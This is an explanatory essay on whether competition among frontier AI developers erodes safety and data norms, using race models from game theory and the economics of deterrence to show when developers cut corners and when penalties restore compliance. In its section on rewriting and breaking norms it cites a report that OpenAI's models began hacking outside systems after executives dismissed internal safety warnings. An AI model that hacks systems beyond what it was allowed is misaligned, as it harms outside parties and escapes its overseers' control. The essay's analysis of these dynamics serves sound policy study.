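# Competitive pressure and the erosion of developer norms in frontier AI

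## Which norms are at stake and who is competing

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Over the past few years, these companies have come to accept certain expectations. They should test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, publish the results, and hold the model back if its safeguards are not good enough. They should also respect the wishes of the people whose writing, pictures and conversations they train on. Laws back some of these expectations, but many hold only as long as a company chooses to follow them. The companies also compete hard for customers, staff and investors, and some observers, including some company executives, think this competition is weakening the expectations.

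### The developers and their rivalry in late 2026

The leading American developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, through Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are now very close. In *AI*, a newsletter comparison from late November, Parekh (2026) gave both the same model score, 174, and described each as worth well over a trillion dollars.

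Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company still made an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It has also committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company depends heavily on its next model arriving on time and selling well.

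Releases come in bursts. In mid-August 2026, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies looked "sort of paused", like cars in a race behind a safety car, though they had no formal agreement to slow down. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all released major models within a single week, according to The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026). The August lull is therefore weak evidence that rivals can hold back together, since an ordinary gap between releases looks the same from outside.

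Governments compete as well. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House said the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that officials then saw China as the main opponent and believed a hands-off policy towards commercial developers was the best way to win. It also describes a more cautious American approach since. Developers can cite the rivalry as a reason not to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a pause in AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Yet he also applauds the White House for steps towards cooperating with China on an incident-reporting hotline.

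### From shared expectation to law

A norm is a shared expectation about how a developer should behave, whether or not a law backs it. The same expectation can take several forms, and how firmly it binds a company depends heavily on the form.

One norm at stake is the expectation that a developer will check a new model for dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a norm can work without being written down, as long as researchers, officials and customers expect the tests and would object to a release without them.

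A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make. The newest large one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" here means AI in general; it is President Trump's preferred name for the technology, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

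- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

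The expectation about testing is in the first layer, now as a promise with signatures under it. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Under a typical framework, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will put certain protections in place before going further. The framework thus attaches thresholds and consequences to the expectation about testing, whereas a two-page accord does not. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A framework usually begins as a voluntary commitment, and the company can normally amend it.

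Laws can make these norms mandatory. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and regulators can fine a company that does not. The line between law and promise can blur, because a statute may require a company to have a framework but let it decide most of the contents. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements.

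The penalties firms expect matter as much as a norm's wording. An enforcement signal is an event or rule from which firms learn how likely, large and quick a penalty for a breach would be. Examples include a fine on a competitor, a court judgment and a new statute with penalties. Signals can also suggest leniency. After Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, a signatory could reasonably conclude that a breach would bring no federal penalty.

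### The main norms

Safety norms are meant to prevent harm from a model, and they cover testing, safeguards, disclosure and restraint. Developers are expected to test a model for dangerous capabilities and unwanted behaviour before releasing it. They are also expected to report the risks they found and what they did about them, in enough detail for outsiders to judge. The most expensive norm to keep is restraint, which means holding back a model whose safeguards are inadequate, even when it is otherwise ready to sell.

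Data norms cover what material a company may collect and train on, and whose permission it needs. Developers should obey the instructions website owners post, usually in a file called robots.txt, telling automated programs which pages to leave alone. Developers should not train on pirated copies of books or other works, and they should ask users for permission before training on their conversations.

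The two groups of norms differ in who notices a violation. A novelist whose book turns up in a training set has a specific complaint and can go to court. The people an untested model might harm usually do not know they are affected until the harm happens, so nobody is in the same position to complain about a skipped test.

### Rewriting a norm and breaking it

Erosion is the weakening of a norm. A company can weaken a norm by rewriting its policy to require less, or by leaving the policy unchanged and failing to follow it.

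Anthropic rewrote a norm in February 2026, when it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that the company still promised to delay as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A developer can also break a norm while its text stays the same, as a signatory of the White House accord would if it never brought in an outside auditor.

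Anyone who has kept the old version of a policy can spot a rewrite, but a breach may be visible only inside the company until an employee, an auditor or a journalist reveals it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public record therefore probably undercounts breaches compared with rewrites. It can also make a company look good if it loosens its policy and then strictly follows the looser version.

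Some rewrites are not erosion. A company might drop a test that turned out to measure nothing useful, or replace a vague promise with a narrower one that it can carry out. Readers can judge a rewrite by whether it permits conduct that the old text ruled out and whether the danger behind the old rule remains.

All of this requires a baseline date, so that the observer can compare the policies and practices of that day with later ones. To detect a rewrite, the observer needs the earlier version of the policy. To detect a breach, the observer needs the text in force when the company acted. For example, whether the OpenAI executives broke a commitment depends on what OpenAI had promised at the time of the warnings, not on the accord signed months later.

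Whether norms appear to have eroded can depend on the starting date. Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous models became weaker between January and spring 2026, but by autumn the company's norms were stronger than they had been in spring. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside specialists with continuing, employee-like access who check whether a developer keeps to its safety practices and commitments. By November, he reported that the company had begun working with them. The twelve frameworks of 2025 show that written norms were spreading across the industry, but individual norms could still have been getting weaker. A claim of erosion is close to untestable without a starting date, and someone who picks the date after seeing the record can reach almost any conclusion.

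### Does competition cause the erosion, and what reverses it?

Many specialists regard competition as a serious danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing one another's reasons. The experts rated 24 risks, assuming nobody took further measures against them. "Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In a second scenario, with pragmatic countermeasures in place, that estimate was no longer above 10%.

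These figures record what experts believe and cannot show that competition weakens norms. The definition the experts were given already described developers racing for advantage and thereby "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so anyone who rated the item had to assume the causal link.

Competition might also strengthen norms. Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but he argues that companies can also compete on safety, in what he calls a race to the top. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an interest in this account. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the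 race and preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei warned about racing, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The mechanism is still plausible, so we also need evidence on whether competition weakens or strengthens norms.

Competition plays little part in other explanations, and the events around Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite show how hard it can be to tell the two kinds apart. At about the same time, the company was refusing to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. The department was putting political pressure on a company for keeping a norm, though Axios, which reported these events, presented them as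 a story about rivalry, and the timing of OpenAI's deal fits that reading. Consumers meanwhile sent Claude to the top of Apple's download charts.

Developers may also change their norms because their beliefs about risk change. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but makes good sense now. His change of mind led towards more caution, but a developer that came to think a danger was smaller could just as sincerely relax a safeguard. Weak rules are another possible cause of erosion. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had stalled broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Finally, rivals may collude to keep a standard low. Collusion can look much like a race from outside,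 since every company's conduct gets worse at once, but the remedy is nearly the opposite, because more competition would help.

An observer needs cases in which one factor changed and the others did not to separate these explanations. If norms weaken after a new rival enters a market, while the rules and the politics stay the same, there is stronger evidence that competition is the cause. If norms recover after a large fine while competition remains just as intense, then enforcement can restore compliance without ending the competition.

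## Why racing makes a norm costly to keep

A company that tests a model before release pays for staff and computing power whether or not it has rivals. In a race, where being first or ahead brings a large reward and care takes time, the company may also fall behind, because a competitor can release its own model and win the customers while the tests run. The cost of keeping the norm then also depends on what other firms do. Researchers have modeled this problem using game theory, with different results about how bad it gets and what would help.

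### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are building the same kind of AI model, and the first to release it will earn $100 billion. Each firm either takes care or cuts corners. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one cuts corners, its chance rises to 80%. A careful release is safe, but one that cuts corners has a 20% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The firm responsible pays a tenth of that, and the public bears the rest.

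A firm that cuts corners and wins therefore expects $90 billion, which is the prize minus 20% of the $50 billion it might have to pay. The table gives each firm's expected earnings in billions of dollars, with firm A's first.

| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 50, 50 | 20, 72 |
| **A cuts corners** | 72, 20 | 45, 45 |

Both firms earn more if both take care than if both cut corners. But A earns more by cutting corners whether B takes care (72 against 50) or cuts corners too (45 against 20), and the same is true for B. This is a collective action problem, in which each party would prefer that all hold back but gains if it does not hold back itself. Game theorists call the two-player version the prisoner's dilemma. When both firms cut corners, each has the same 50% chance of winning as when both take care, but together they earn $10 billion less, and the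 public's expected loss rises from nothing to $90 billion.

If the responsible firm must pay 40% of the damage instead of 10%, cutting corners against a careful rival yields $48 billion, slightly less than the $50 billion from taking care, so mutual care can last. This becomes possible at a share of 37.5%. Between 37.5% and 60%, taking care is the better choice only if the rival does too. At 40%, for example, a firm whose rival cuts corners earns $30 billion by doing the same and $20 billion by taking care. Above 60%, taking care is more profitable whatever the rival does.

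A bigger prize has the opposite effect. If the firm still pays 40% but the prize doubles to $200 billion, cutting corners against a careful rival yields $128 billion and care yields $100 billion, so mutual care breaks down again. The outcome depends on the firm's own loss relative to the prize. A norm that firms kept easily in a small market can therefore fail as the market grows, even if the law and everyone's beliefs about the danger stay the same.

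### Teams, enmity and information

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

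A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1. A large μ means that teams differ so much in skill that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

When no team knows any capabilities, even its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference in value to the team between its own success and a rival's. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Below full safety, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves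 the level of safety.

Knowledge changes the result. When each team knows its own capability, weak teams compensate by taking more risk. When everyone knows everything, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead, so its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. Setting μ = 2 in the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
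|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins against many others. When skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for every team to know all teams' capabilities than only its own.

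When teams' capabilities are public knowledge, a team tied for the lead takes no precautions at all. That is worrying because Anthropic and OpenAI were tied in late 2026, although equal scores are only a rough measure of how close two companies are. Teams in the model cut corners even though a disaster would wipe out everything they could have won, because the most a team can lose is the value of the prize. In the two-firm example, too, a firm that stood to lose only $100 billion would cut corners.

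### Speed gains and the chance of being found out

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which players tend to imitate the strategies of whoever is earning more, instead of calculating what to do. Pairs of players race through W rounds of development towards a final prize B, sharing a smaller benefit b in each round. A SAFE player pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE player skips the cost and moves at a faster speed s, but with probability p_r suffers a setback that destroys all its earnings. In each round, others may also discover its unsafe work, in which case it earns nothing for that round. Some players are always safe and some always unsafe, while others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

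When the prize is close, the income from individual rounds hardly matters. Two safe players each earn B/2W per round. Two unsafe players each earn s times as much, but lose it with probability p_r. Safety is therefore better for the group when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s. For safe behaviour to spread, however, it has to earn more on average than unsafe behaviour against both kinds of opponent. A safe player gets almost nothing against an unsafe one, so p_r has to exceed 1 − 1/(3s).

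Individual and collective interests conflict when the risk of a setback lies between two thresholds. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, all developers would be better off behaving safely once the risk passes 33%, but unsafe behaviour still prevails until the risk reaches 78%. The gap between the thresholds widens in a race among more than two teams, because one unsafe team is enough to beat the rest. There is no such conflict below the lower threshold, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation in that range would reduce welfare.

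Neither threshold depends on the chance of being found out. An exposed player loses one round's income, which is trivial compared with a prize it could soon win. The result for short races is the same even if the player also loses its income in every later round. Detection matters much more in long races, where firms depend on income from their current products. In these races, safe players and copiers usually do better than unsafe ones, and Han and colleagues find cases in which more risk-taking would raise welfare. But they measure welfare as the racers' average payoff, and an AI disaster would also hurt people outside the race, so these cases are weak support for encouraging risk.

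### More firms, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats speed and safety as competing uses of the same resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In the model, spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of existential catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When a fixed total of industry resources is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. One possible reason, suggested by the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, is that a firm's precautions matter only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals.

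They also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, yet they race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

In the two-firm example, suppose a disaster now costs each firm $400 billion, whichever of them causes it. If its rival cuts corners, a firm loses least by cutting corners too, with an expected loss of $30 billion. Taking care instead would raise that loss to $44 billion, because the firm would win less often and would only reduce the chance of disaster from 20% to 16%. Leaving the race would raise it to $80 billion.

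Standard investment theory would predict more patience, since waiting is more valuable when a mistake would do more damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this prediction fails for AGI because a shared catastrophe cancels out of each racer's decision. In the example, this would be exactly right if one firm's caution had no effect on the probability of disaster. But it does reduce that probability a little, so a large enough disaster would make caution worthwhile.

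With the same numbers, one firm's restraint can slow its rival. If A commits to taking care in a way that B can see and A cannot undo, B expects $50 billion from taking care and only $16 billion from cutting corners, so it takes care too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a credible commitment to slower, safer development can lead competitors to slow down and leave everyone better off. The commitment has to be credible, because a firm that thinks its rival will go back to racing has no reason to wait. The danger to the firms also has to be large. With the original numbers, when the danger was smaller, B would have earned $72 billion by cutting corners while A took care.

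Restricting computing power or other resources is a common proposal for slowing AI, but in Dziuda's model its effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of doom once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, and raise it if the number is above. When there are few firms, they can put extra resources into safety as well as speed, so a cap or tax may take away money that would have gone into safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This advice depends on the firms using the support for safety, and having fewer firms would also make collusion easier.

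### How much restraint would spread

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab has less reason to hold back because it bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds and improves its odds of a commercial prize by arriving early. In the model, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

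If only one lab slows to the common rule's pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. If a lab slows only slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab would keep without winning. Gan also tests raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to 54%. This is why Gan expects that the White House accord, which lets each company choose its own speed, will not slow the race.

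These figures describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose the 50% share. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, competition for the prize explains less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two ways of calculating it.

Profit-seeking firms might also restrain one another without any rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

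If racing carries a constant hazard rate below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and are better off than if they both paced. Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. Between these thresholds, either pattern can persist. The firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle region runs from a hazard rate of 0.5 to 1. The firms' beliefs about risk can therefore affect whether they face a dilemma at all, as well as how careful each one is.

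### Competition as a source of safety

In most industries, companies compete without a collapse in product safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, attributes this to market forces, liability law and regulation. Customers who can judge a product's safety pay less for a dangerous one or avoid it. A failure damages the maker's reputation, and injured people sue. The drug industry also rewards speed, but these pressures make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises the minimum level of safety.

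The two-firm example can include customers. If the original numbers otherwise hold, but buyers can recognise a hurried model and will pay only $70 billion for it, cutting corners against a careful rival yields 48. Care yields 50, so competition for customers sustains the norm. Job candidates who prefer a responsible employer, as in Amodei's account of a race to the top, have a similar effect. But if many buyers cannot tell the difference and the hurried model earns $85 billion, cutting corners yields 60 and the norm fails.

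Courts could do more by making the firm pay for all $500 billion of the damage, since care would then be its best choice whatever the rival did. But a firm with only $150 billion in assets cannot pay more than that, and at $150 billion cutting corners becomes profitable again. An insurer could charge careless firms more in advance, provided it could measure the risk and afford the claim. In 2019, Askell and colleagues thought that the largest losses from AI might exceed what any company or insurer could cover, and that even experts had very limited means of measuring how dangerous a system was. Testing has improved since then, but the inconclusive biological-weapons tests of 2025 show that the danger is still hard to measure.

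The people harmed by misuse are often not the developer's customers. If a model deletes a business's files or leaks its data, the business can switch to another supplier, but it loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to attack someone else. Competition may therefore strengthen norms about reliability while weakening norms about catastrophic misuse, and a company's good record on reliability is poor evidence that it guards against such misuse.

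Even incomplete liability helps, because it reduces how much firms need to trust one another. Askell and colleagues reason that a firm should cooperate when cooperating has a higher expected value than defecting, given how likely it thinks others are to cooperate. In the two-firm example, a firm that pays 40% of the damage should take care only if it is at least 83% sure that its rival will, but a firm that pays 50% needs to be only 33% sure.

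### The assumptions that decide the result

The value of being first matters most. All the models that predict corner-cutting assume it is substantial, but Askell and colleagues point out that it may not be. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and AI development may have no finish line, so companies may keep gaining and losing the lead. Frontier developers now release models so often that a company might lose little lasting market share by delaying a release for a few weeks. But a company with spending commitments as large as Anthropic's cannot easily wait for customers to come back.

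Much also depends on whether one firm's restraint changes what the others do. In a true prisoner's dilemma it does not, because racing is each side's best choice regardless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies this as a central tenet of the case for racing and disputes it, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits may be overestimated. The models support that objection when the danger to the racers is large, but when most of the harm falls on outsiders, a rival can take advantage of the firm that slows down.

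Whether firms should be able to see one another's progress depends on how often they can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close mostly gives it a reason to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep adjusting, and each holds back partly because the other would notice a breach and start racing. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes mutual restraint impossible.

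## When the threat of a penalty keeps firms compliant

In the two-firm example, taking care became more profitable once the firm responsible for a disaster had to pay for enough of the damage. The example assumed that the firm would always pay. In practice, a regulator may never notice a breach, may notice it and do nothing, or may take years to collect the penalty. Deterrence means using the prospect of a penalty to keep an actor from breaking a rule. It depends on the penalty's certainty (how likely it is), severity (how large it is) and celerity (how soon it comes).

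### The break-even probability

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. He meant this to cover tax evasion and other business offences as well as robbery.

Suppose a firm gains g by breaking a rule and faces a penalty F with probability p. If it escapes punishment it keeps g, and otherwise it ends up with g − F. On average the breach earns it (1 − p) × g + p × (g − F), which simplifies to g − p × F. Breaking the rule therefore pays when

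g > p × F.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Dividing both sides by F gives the break-even probability, g/F. A firm will comply only if it thinks punishment is more likely than this.

Suppose a developer can save $10 million by skipping a required safety test, and the fine for skipping it is $100 million. The developer breaks even if the probability of a fine is 10%. If the regulator detects 30% of skipped tests and fines half of the firms it catches, that probability is 15%. The expected penalty is then $15 million, and the developer runs the test. If the regulator detects only 10%, the expected penalty falls to $5 million and skipping the test becomes profitable. The regulator could restore compliance by catching more firms, by fining more of those it catches, or by raising the fine above $200 million.

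Doubling the probability has the same effect in this formula as doubling the fine. Becker showed that this is true only of people who are indifferent to risk. Those who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty, and those who enjoy it respond more to a higher probability. Since catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, the theory implies that it is best to punish a few offenders very heavily, unless offenders enjoy risk. Becker noted, however, that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. A government that regards an AI developer as a national asset might similarly hesitate to impose a ruinous fine.

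### What a race adds

When a firm has rivals, a breach can give it an advantage over them as well as save it money. Suppose that skipping the test lets the developer release its model a month earlier, and that this raises its chance of winning a $200 million contract from 50% to 60%. The head start is worth another $20 million on average. If V is the value of the advantage over rivals, a breach is profitable when g + V > p × F, and the break-even probability of punishment rises from 10% to 30%. A 15% chance of punishment was enough to deter this developer when it had no rival, but is now too low even though the rule and the fine haven't changed.

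Delay weakens the penalty further, because the firm can invest the money until the fine is due. If the firm earns a return r each year, a fine F due in T years has a present cost of F/(1 + r)^T. At 10% a year, a $100 million fine due in four years costs $68 million today, so the break-even probability rises to 44%. By then the customer has signed the contract, and the fine does not give the careful rival another chance to win it. Volkswagen's penalties, for example, came years after it began selling cars with software that cheated emissions tests.

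A firm also cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed parties that cannot pay the full amount a court awards against them. Someone with $30,000 in assets, he pointed out, will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. If A is what the firm can pay when the penalty falls due, a breach pays when

g + V > p × min(F, A) / (1 + r)^T,

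where min(F, A) means the smaller of the two amounts. If the developer can pay only $40 million, the fine costs it $27 million today, which is less than the $30 million it gains. Even certain punishment would not deter it.

| What the developer takes into account | Gain from the breach | Present cost of the penalty | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money saved on the test | $10m | $100m | 10% |
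| Also its position against rivals | $30m | $100m | 30% |
| Also a four-year delay | $30m | $68m | 44% |
| Also a limit of $40m on what it can pay | $30m | $27m | none: the breach always pays |

A fast regulator avoids the discount and can also block the release before the customer chooses a supplier. The developer then loses its $20 million head start as well as the $40 million it can pay, so the break-even probability is 30/60, or 50%. In a race, an order that halts or withdraws a product can therefore deter a firm that a fine would not, if the order comes before the race is over.

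### Harm that no firm can pay for

The limit on what a firm can pay matters most for catastrophes. For example, a precaution that costs $400 million and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5% would prevent $5 billion of expected damage, so it is well worth the money. But suppose the developer has $50 billion in assets and must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The precaution would then reduce its expected payment from $500 million to $250 million, a saving smaller than the precaution's cost. Making the developer liable for $2 trillion would not change this, because it could still pay only $50 billion. Punishing a few offenders very heavily fails for the same reason, since a firm ignores any part of the penalty that it could never pay.

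Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took less care than it should have. Spending $400 million on the precaution would then spare the developer the whole expected payment of $500 million, so the precaution would be worth taking. If the firm had less than $40 billion, though, even a negligence rule would not give it enough reason to take the precaution. The rule also requires a court to decide how much care was enough.

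Another solution is to fine the developer for omitting the precaution, without waiting for a disaster. If the fine is $1 billion and the chance of being caught is 50%, the expected penalty is $500 million. That exceeds the cost of the precaution, and the developer can easily pay the fine. Shavell discussed this kind of direct safety regulation and warned that its success depends on the regulator's ability to write sensible rules. It also does not deter firms that follow the rules but should not be in such a dangerous business.

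Shavell's other remedies also have drawbacks. If an insurer cannot tell how careful a firm is, compulsory insurance may lead the firm to take even less care than it would uninsured. In his example, a power company worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant, and may then skip safety inspections that do not affect its premium. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also examined rules that let only firms with enough assets take part in a dangerous activity. These rules can exclude small firms whose work would be worth the risk. The threat of prison can deter managers even if the company's assets are too small to pay for the harm, but Shavell noted that imprisonment is costly for society.

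### Certainty, severity and speed

Most of the evidence on deterrence concerns individuals who commit ordinary crimes. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed this evidence several times, concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He bases this partly on five studies of imprisonment that he considers convincing.

Three of the studies found no clear effect from harsher punishment. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, did not noticeably reduce gun homicides. In Florida, offending fell only slightly at 18, when much tougher adult penalties begin to apply, and the fall was far from statistically significant. In a national survey, young men who had reached the age of adult liability thought they were 5.2 percentage points more likely to go to jail for stealing a car, but there was no convincing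 sign that they committed fewer crimes. However, a study of California's "three strikes" law found that people who risked 25 years or more in prison for their next serious conviction had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar offenders who did not. Nagin adds that the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

A short but nearly certain punishment worked much better. In a randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced a short, imminent jail term for refusing. Nagin attributes this to the diminishing returns of severity. A punishment has to be unpleasant enough to matter, but lengthening an already long sentence achieves little. People also lose jobs and friends simply for being arrested, whatever the sentence.

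Researchers know less about celerity, the speed of punishment, partly because it is hard to measure. Some people would rather get a prison sentence over with, so a quicker one may not deter more. Nagin points out that this ambiguity doesn't apply to fines, which are always better to pay later. Tyler (2024) ranks likelihood as the most important factor, followed by speed and then size. But a general ranking can mislead, because in the expected-penalty formula each factor's effect depends on the others. For example, raising a fine is useless if nobody expects to pay it, as is making a trivially small fine more likely. According to *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), most deterrence research overlooks this interaction.

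### From individuals to companies

The evidence on companies is much weaker. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) gathered 265 studies of laws, inspections, punishments and other official measures against corporate offending. Of the 25 average effects they calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Across ten company-level estimates, the average correlation between punishment and compliance was about 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18. More rigorous studies tended to find smaller effects.

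These results do not show that punishment fails to deter companies. Many of the studies compared firms at a single point in time. Because regulators often concentrate on the worst offenders, heavily punished firms can look less compliant in such comparisons even if punishment improves their behaviour. The review also combined very different penalties and offences, from price-fixing to pollution.

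Companies might respond to penalties differently from individuals. Becker interpreted the greater effect of certainty of punishment than of severity as a sign that offenders enjoy risk. A large company whose shareholders spread their money across many businesses may be closer to indifferent to risk, in which case severity would matter as much as certainty. But if the fine already equals everything the company can pay, only certainty and speed can make the threat stronger.

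The person who decides to break the rule may also not be the one who pays the fine. A manager might earn a bonus for an early release and leave before the fine arrives, so a penalty large enough to deter the shareholders may not deter the manager. Conversely, Simpson and colleagues suggest that managers with personal ties to regulators, or with responsibility for compliance, may fear embarrassment or dismissal even when the company as a whole hardly reacts. We should therefore be cautious about applying findings on prison sentences to corporate fines. The finding most likely to apply to both is that a threat has little effect on those who do not expect it to be enforced.

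### What one firm's fine teaches the others

A fine can affect firms that did not pay it. General deterrence is the effect of a threatened or observed punishment on everyone who might break a rule, while specific deterrence is its effect on the offender. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, measured both among 217 large American pulp and paper mills. The mills had to report every month how much of two common water pollutants they discharged. Between 1988 and 1996, the authorities fined them 24 times, with an average fine of $48,000.

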